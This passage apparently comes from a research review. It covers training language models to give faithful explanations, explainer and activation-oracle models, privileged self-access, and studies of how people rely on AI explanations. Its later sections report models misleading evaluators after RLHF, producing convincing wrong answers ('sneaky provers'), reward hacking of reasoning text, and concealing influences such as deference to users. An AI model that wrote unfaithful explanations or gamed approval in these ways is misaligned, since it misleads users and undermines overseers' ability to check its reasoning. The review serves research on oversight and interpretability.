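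In Doi and colleagues' table, the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it learned to name words, although they write that training didn't significantly reduce accuracy. The drop makes the faithfulness scores harder to interpret. A model that has become less sure of its answers may change them more readily when any word is blacked out, so its explanations would pass more often without being better chosen. Blacking out a random word for comparison would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

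They also considered whether the models had just learned a trick. The trained model often named words such as "hate" and "love" in tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" in news. They take this as a sign of a more general ability. But a model could produce the same pattern by always naming the most typical word for the topic, without any information about what had influenced its answer.

### A general objective for consistency

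Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose treating all of this as one kind of training. Ordinary methods score each response alone. They would score related responses together, using a function $\phi$ that is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't:

$$\max_\theta \; \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective, such as imitating good answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

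For a chain of thought, the second question would change something the reasoning presents as decisive. If a model reasons that Janet bakes with four of her eggs, the trainer can change the four to five. The model should then answer $16. If it still answers $18, its reasoning and its behavior are inconsistent.

The proposal usefully distinguishes between correcting a model's description of its behavior and changing the behavior to match the description. A model that claims to judge the donut case on its merits but actually defers to the user could become consistent by admitting that it defers or by no longer deferring. Hase and Potts's training aims for the first, but most users would presumably prefer the second.

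Pres and colleagues argue for a research direction and don't report new training results. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency score with bland answers that never contradict each other, so they keep the ordinary objective in the formula. They also leave open when consistency would reduce useful flexibility. They answer critics who expect defining $\phi$ to be the hard part by arguing that checking whether two responses agree is easier than writing consistent responses from scratch. That is plausible for the egg problem, but it is harder to define what a loan explanation implies about an application that differs in several ways.

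Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to consistency tests also applies to this training objective, which would fully reward a model whose answers and explanations merely happen to agree.

### Reporting influences or recognizing cues

The best evidence that models learn something general is their performance on new material. Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, on MMLU questions and tested it on three other datasets. Its G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points, with an increase from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions. Models also learned to report kinds of cue they had never trained on.

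However, a simple rule could produce much of this. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, every opinion favors a wrong answer, and the model can see its own answer when it explains it. It could therefore mention the opinion whenever its answer matches the one suggested. This would usually be right, because a model that gives the suggested wrong answer has probably been swayed, and it would work on any dataset. No such rule exists for random words, which would explain why only the disclosure of opinions transferred to new datasets.

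An accurate report is even easier to produce when the model writes its reasoning before the answer. The model can write that it will defer to the user and then do so, and the report will be accurate because the answer follows from it. This helps the reader, but it doesn't require the model to detect influences that affect its answer without passing through the text.

Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on freely changed questions. In another experiment, they put the cue in the second question instead of the first, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss, and its explanation didn't help when the guess was wrong, such as when it discussed an answer key but the actual cue was a professor's opinion. Ordinary prompts pose the same problem on a larger scale, because any detail might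 affect the answer and nothing marks the ones that do.

Optimizing reasoning text further in this way can also make it less informative. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model can learn to write steps that look sound to a scorer but have little to do with its answer.

A more demanding test would use influences that nobody planted. Researchers could train a model to report the influence of planted opinions and answer keys, then run Arcuschin and colleagues' search on its loan decisions. If the model had learned to report what influences it, it should mention an applicant's religion more often than it did before training when religion changes the decision, but not when it doesn't.

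## Training models to describe their internal computation

A model can learn to name the details that influenced its answer without learning to say how it used them. Interpretability researchers can measure some of this processing in the model's activations, and trainers can use these measurements as correct answers too.

### Measurements as the answer key

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call the model under study the target and the model that describes it the explainer. An interpretability method $T$ takes the target $M$ and a question $q$ about its computation, and returns an answer in words. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ more likely to give that answer by lowering

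$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(M, q) \mid q\big)\right]$$

This is the usual loss for imitating example texts, but here the examples come from measurements of a model.

One of the three tasks is to describe what a feature responds to. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers insert the feature, a list of numbers, into the explainer's prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The correct descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public database. A language model wrote them after reading texts on which each feature was active.

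Another task is to predict what happens when someone replaces an activation. For example, the target model would answer "France" to the prompt "Paris is the capital of". The researchers overwrite its activation at one word with the activation from "Rome is the capital of". If the answer becomes "Italy", the explainer should predict that change.

In the remaining task, a multiple-choice question ends with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what.

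### Which model explains Llama best

Li and colleagues trained several explainers on single features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on new features and on full activations, which combine many features and were not in the training data.

| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 97% |
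| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | – |
| Untrained copy, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | – |

For new features, a language model compared each description with the Neuronpedia label. For full activations, a simulator used the description to predict how strongly each word in a text would match the activation. The score is 100 times the correlation between these predictions and the real values. The last column compares the two models' activations on the same text.

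The copy beat Qwen by almost 29 points on full activations and also beat a Llama model nearly nine times its size. On new features, the gaps were only 6 and 2 points. So Qwen and the larger Llama had learned to describe single features fairly well, but on full activations both did worse than looking up the nearest training label.

The untrained copy also beat them on full activations. Its score is inflated because it counts the best of five attempts, but the result still suggests that much of the copy's advantage existed before explanation training.

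### Privileged access or family resemblance

People have privileged access to some of their thoughts, which they can know in a way an observer can't. Li and colleagues propose something similar for language models. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computation will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain it.

The table supports this for Qwen and the larger Llama but not for the target's close relatives. Llama-3-8B is a different model from Llama-3.1-8B, yet it scored 49.3 and the copy scored 49.7, a difference within the margin of error. The instruction-tuned version scored less than three points lower.

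Having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. The larger Llama needs a projection, a set of numbers that converts the target model's activations to its own format. The larger Llama scored 12.6 with a randomly initialized projection and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the projection to align the two models' activations, although it started with the same knowledge both times.

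Another experiment contradicts the hypothesis as worded. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the copy scored 43.5 on new features and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1. Li and colleagues think the abilities gained from instruction tuning outweighed the small mismatch in activations. That is plausible, but the result still means that a related model can describe a model's features better than the model's own copy can.

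This also isn't self-explanation in the strict sense, because the researchers freeze the target model and train a copy to describe it. Training changes the copy's computation, but its descriptions still refer to the original. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that explaining an existing model is more useful. In the feature task, the copy doesn't have to examine its own internals, because the researchers extract the numbers and give them to it.

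*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes a stricter approach by training a model to report its own activations, such as the value of a particular neuron at the word "hello". The prompt describes the neuron's location in words but doesn't give its value, so the model has to get the value from somewhere in its own computation.

### What the copy may be doing instead

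The other two tasks gave larger gains from training. These are the shares of exactly correct predictions about Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

But the trained copy hardly needed the activation. When Li and colleagues trained it without showing it the replacement, it still got 59.9% right, more than Llama did with the replacement. Most of its advantage must therefore come from reading the same text as the target and reacting to it the same way.

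The hint task allows a similar shortcut. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 929 of 1,395 test questions (67%). A hint chosen at random from four options would disagree with Qwen's own answer about 75% of the time, so Qwen must have followed roughly nine in ten of the hints that disagreed with it. A copy of Qwen can therefore do well by answering the question as if there were no hint and predicting a change whenever that answer differs from the hint. It doesn't need to know how the hint took effect. Llama can try the same shortcut, but its answers often differ from Qwen's.

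### Predicting one's own behavior

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) earlier tested, in *Looking Inward*, whether models have privileged access to their own behavior. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers without writing any reasoning first. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its response would be "u".

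On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time, so the gap wasn't simply due to GPT-4o being the weaker model. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

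In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o further to change how it behaved, without training it on any questions about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by self-simulation, working out internally what it would write and then identifying the property. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs, because a model can perhaps work out one word in advance but not the sentiment of a whole movie review. Self-simulation also fits the shortcut in the hint task.

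Their most relevant result for explanations is negative. They trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions like "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. So at least in this test, Llama had no advantage over another model in predicting what would change its own answers.

Other studies have found no privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged whether they had written a text at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick words. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on other models' text. These models had not been fine-tuned for the task and may lack a skill that fine-tuning could bring out, as it did in Binder and colleagues' study.

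*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for family resemblance, meaning how similar two models' predictions are. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and so far the favorable conditions have mostly been fine-tuning on short answers.

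### Models that answer questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question about another model's activations, not just the narrow kind that Neuronpedia labels cover. Their million training examples needed no interpretability labels, because the answers came from the text that had produced the activations. Questions included whether a movie review was positive, what tone a model's instructions called for, and which words came just before the ones that produced the activations.

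They then asked about information that was not in the text. In one test, developers had trained a model to help users guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. Given the model's activations, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. It got about 14% of the facts right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

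These results are impressive for an auditor with no other leads, but an oracle that is usually wrong is hard to rely on. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess, don't express uncertainty, and reveal nothing about the mechanism behind an answer.

An oracle can also answer correctly from its own knowledge rather than the target model's. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier methods on questions such as which currency the United States uses, comparing a trained activation reader with an ordinary model that saw only the text. With Llama, both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68% and the activation reader 61%. A model that can tell the text mentions the United States can answer "dollar" whether or not the target model knows the answer.

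When the reader model was given knowledge that the target lacked, it tended to answer from its own knowledge and attribute the answer to the target. The secret-word test partly avoids this problem, because the word is in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. But for ordinary questions, a description of the target's "thoughts" may instead describe what the reader knows about the topic.

### Descriptions without labels

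Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with correct answers altogether. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training lowers the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

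where AR is the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts that make this error small. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this formula requires the text to be readable or even related to what the activation represents. They keep it readable by first training both models on summaries that Claude wrote and by penalizing drift. The descriptions still include false details, such as a particular king when the input text mentions only his dynasty.

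Recovering an activation from its description is weak evidence that the description is true, because text can identify an activation without describing it accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, in which the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

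A better test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, but it shows that the description reflected something Claude was using.

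### What a model can put into words

Some of a model's computation may not be available for it to report at all. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a way to find the part that is. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

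This is the average effect of a small change in the activation at position $t$ on the model's last layer, at that position or a later one. They average over a thousand prompts to capture what the model is generally disposed to output, rather than what it outputs in one context. The result links each word in the vocabulary to a direction in the activations. The activations that can be built from a few of these directions make up what they call the J-space.

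In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" showed up in the J-space just before Claude answered. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

The method is built from effects on output, so some link with what Claude says was guaranteed. A more informative test split Claude's representation of a concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the outside part was swapped with equal strength.

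Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to a person who can describe a plan but not how their brain adjusts their posture. When Claude continued a story set in the past, it chose words in the correct tense, but "past" appeared in the J-space only when the prompt asked when the story was set. This is worrying for anyone who asks a model for its reasons, because information can shape an answer without being in a form the model can readily report, and a question about it may prompt the model to work out a reply it hadn't needed before.

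The method can also miss reportable concepts that take a phrase to express, because it finds only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary.

### When the answer key is wrong

A model trained on measurements can only be as trustworthy as those measurements. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that received the lowest possible score. Only about 28% were clear mistakes by the explainer. About 44% of the low scores were due to vague or wrong labels, and another 11% to the grading model. The rest involved features that are almost never active. In one case, the explainer correctly described a feature that responded to phrases like "rather than" as representing contrasts, but the official label was for technical and computational terms.

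They conclude that the scores may understate how good the explainer is. But they checked only its apparent failures, so they would have missed cases where it repeated a wrong label and was scored as correct. Training can smooth out random errors in the labels, which may be why the explainer's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the labels did (45.1 compared with 43.3). But if the labeling model makes the same mistake every time, the explainer will learn to make it too.

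Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, not how it affects the answer. Replacing activations tests their effect, but the researchers averaged the new activation over eight or nine layers and inserted that average into every one of them, which put the target in a state it would never reach by itself. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, as it is when someone deletes a reasoning step. Removing a hint is the soundest of the three measurements because the target then reads an ordinary question.

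### What these descriptions add

The reasons a model gives a user are about the subject of the question, such as how many eggs Janet has left. A description of the model's computation could include information that those reasons leave out, for instance that the model would have answered $26 without the leaked key.

So far, though, these descriptions cover only parts of a model's computation. None of Li and colleagues' tasks requires a model to explain how the target combined its features into an answer. To teach a model to report that it added 36 and 59 partly by lookup, trainers would need many examples of traced additions, and tracing each one is laborious. It would help that a copy of the target learns from few examples. With 0.8% of the feature labels, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower.

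The explainer also answers only the question it gets, so a user who asks why the model chose B won't hear about the hint unless someone asks about it. Cheah and colleagues found the same gap between detecting an influence and disclosing it.

Unlike most written reasons, these descriptions are easy to test one at a time. If an explainer predicts that removing a sentence would change a loan decision, an auditor can remove the sentence and run the model again. Li and colleagues say that people should always check such claims this way when the stakes are high. The explainer is then mainly useful for choosing which of thousands of possible experiments to run. The auditor should also run some experiments that the explainer predicts will have no effect, because otherwise any influence it hasn't learned to report would go untested.

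## What human readers gain from explanations

An auditor can rerun a model to test a description of its computation, but most people who read an explanation can't, so they have to decide from the text whether to accept the answer. Researchers often ask such readers how good an explanation was, but the ratings may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI system's responses. When a response included an explanation but no sources, people rated the response's justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong.

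### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Measuring it takes two rates, because a reader who accepts everything does perfectly on right answers and fails on every wrong one. Suppose someone judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, first without explanations and then with them:

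| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| With explanations | 80 | 60 | 70% | 60% |

The explanations made this reader much more trusting, but the 20 extra right answers accepted are offset by 20 extra wrong ones.

The result also depends on how often the model is right. If that share is $p$, and the reader accepts a share $a$ of right answers and $b$ of wrong ones, the share of correct judgments is

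$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If the model were right 90% of the time, explanations would raise the accuracy of the reader in the table from 60% to 76%. They would look useful, even though the reader would still accept more of the wrong answers than without them and could reach 90% by accepting every answer. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore miss that readers have become less vigilant.

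### Explanations compared with sources

Kim and colleagues' experiment used questions that most people get wrong, and the system was right half the time. Each response gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column below averages the results for right and wrong answers.

| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
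|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, so sources improved their decisions more. But if the system had been right 90% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, people would have made the correct decision about 74% of the time with both explanations and sources, compared with about 69% with sources alone.

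The system's sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every AI system's sources. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. When the system was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

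People also noticed contradictions. One response claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions could explain part of this gap.

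An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar weakness in explanations. It asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some saw only the claim, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated. Accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, while reading the passages took two and a half.

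The average includes the 22% of claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. On those claims, people who saw its explanation were correct only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages and 49% for people who saw neither. Showing both raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. People who overruled a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

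That kind of help depends on the model being inconsistent. If a model argues consistently for a wrong answer, readers have no contradiction to notice, so training for smoother explanations could remove one of their best warning signs. Steps that readers can check against a source or redo themselves are useful even when the explanation is consistent. For example, if an explanation claims that Janet's muffins use other eggs, anyone can compare that claim with the question, however well the rest reads.

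### Arguing both sides

Si and colleagues also tried showing people one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. On the claims that GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation got wrong, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%. On the claims it got right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because they no longer had a single verdict to follow. At these rates, people are more accurate overall with the ordinary explanation whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time.

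Many readers chose the argument that sounded stronger, which doesn't work if the model invents facts for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against this claim correctly put him fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, repeated the comparison with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They showed high-school graduates the model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. These readers knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two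 columns.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning persuaded people without informing them. Their results don't support so sharp a contrast. The full reasoning led to the same share of correct judgments as the two-sided explanation, and it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2. The best groups' gain of 6.6 points over the group shown nothing could also be due to chance. With about 200 judgments per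 group, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the judgments are treated as independent.

Readers accept wrong answers least often when they see the two-sided explanation, as in Si and colleagues' study. That makes it attractive when accepting a wrong answer would do more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although people who saw the full reasoning were among the best at judging the answers. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) suggests why people may dislike such text. Its participants, who tried to find errors in long reasoning, complained that it was repetitive and lacked a summary. When the model corrected itself or branched off, they lost track of which premises supported which conclusions. Some searched the web or compared the steps with what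 they already knew, which requires steps that a reader can check separately.

### Length and stated uncertainty

A long explanation can make readers trust an answer more without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o (all now outdated) was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

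The researchers measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' computations thus contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from their explanations.

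One remedy is to state that doubt in the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. The researchers then kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were more accurate and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. This simulates an honest system rather than testing one, and it works only if the model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right.

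Knowing when to doubt an answer didn't help participants choose the right one on multiple-choice questions. Their answers were no more accurate when the stated uncertainty matched the model's confidence, because most of them knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Stated uncertainty should be more useful to people who can look up the answer or ask an expert, which participants in this study couldn't do.

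*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found no reliable difference in agreement between brief and extensive reasoning. Participants agreed with the AI's recommendation 90.0% of the time with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning, compared with 88.7% when they saw no reasoning. The two studies may not conflict, since this one measured agreement and the other measured confidence, and a reader who has already decided to agree can still become more confident.

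### Readers with knowledge of their own

In another part of the same experiment, participants had relevant information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so. Seeing the AI's reasoning still raised their agreement with the AI from 77.3% to more than 81%. An explanation can distract readers from what they know, even when that knowledge is the main reason to involve a person.

Readers' own knowledge can also mislead them. When participants in Si and colleagues' study rejected a correct explanation, they had most often relied on their own knowledge or a guess. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the model's answers.

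Palod and colleagues found that the best kind of explanation depended on the reader. The model's reasoning, or a summary of it, seemed to help most when people were familiar with the problem. Arguments for and against the answer helped most when people weren't confident they could solve it. This makes sense, because checking a derivation takes some knowledge of the subject, while a list of objections gives a less knowledgeable reader a reason to hesitate. But the groups had only 25 people each, so dividing them further leaves little data for each comparison.

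In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

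Chanda and colleagues measured appropriate reliance only where the physician's first answer and CORA's differed in correctness. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Citations were closely related to both results:

| | Citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
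|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is alarming, but the physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported CORA's answer. Physicians who already believed the answer may have read the citation more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show that citations caused physicians to accept wrong answers.

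This is also consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources protect readers. A source can protect a reader when it visibly conflicts with the answer, but a source that seems to agree with a wrong answer misleads the reader further.

The counts also imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of these cases, so the physicians did worse with its help than they would have by always accepting its answer. Other medical studies have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians agree more with suggested diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors.

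### Training on people's approval

If readers accept convincing mistakes, training a model on their approval could produce more such mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for responses that people approve of, usually as predicted by another model trained on their ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after this training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each response. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students who could program had ten minutes to test each one.

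Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65% on the passages (47% to 70% with a different reward) and from 30% to 48% on programs. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often and included more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests the evaluators wrote.

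These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing a model for people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them.

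We therefore can't tell from Wen and colleagues' figures how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. If the bugs affected only the training, the evaluators' judgments still show that people accept some wrong answers much more readily than others. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers are better evidence that a model can learn to write convincing wrong answers, though the researchers rewarded this on purpose.

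### Models as substitutes for human readers

People are too slow and expensive to judge every response during training, so most methods for training checkable reasons use a model in place of a human reader. Whether that works depends on what the substitute is used for. To test whether people would be fooled, a developer needs a substitute that makes the same mistakes people do. But if that substitute provided the reward, it would teach the model being trained to exploit those mistakes.

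Wen and colleagues' programming reward favored programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those judgments. The reward predicted human approval well partly because it missed some of the same errors people did, which also made it a poor guide to correctness.

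A better substitute for human readers in setting the reward would catch errors that people miss while still requiring text that people can follow. Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier came closest, though only on grade-school math, because people could still check the solutions of the model it helped train. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted a model's answers much as human readers did. This is also encouraging, but predicting a model's answer is a different task from noticing that the answer is wrong.

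*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared how well people and models find errors in reasoning. The researchers took reasoning about 400 moral scenarios that combined images and text, and introduced contradictions, invented details or omissions. Models caught most contradictions and invented details but were much less reliable at noticing omissions. The paper describes people as similarly selective, and reports that they often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion.

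Omissions are a serious problem for training because a model reader that can't tell when a reason is missing won't penalize an explanation for leaving one out, such as a leaked answer key or an applicant's religion.

A model reader can agree with people on most solutions and still miss every mistake. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are right. People accept all 90 and one of the ten wrong ones, while the model reader accepts all 100. The two agree on 91 solutions, but the model reader has caught none of the errors. A fairer test is to give both the same solutions and compare how many right ones and how many wrong ones each accepts. Developers would need to repeat this test during training, because a model rewarded when the model reader accepts its solutions may learn to write ones that people would judge differently.
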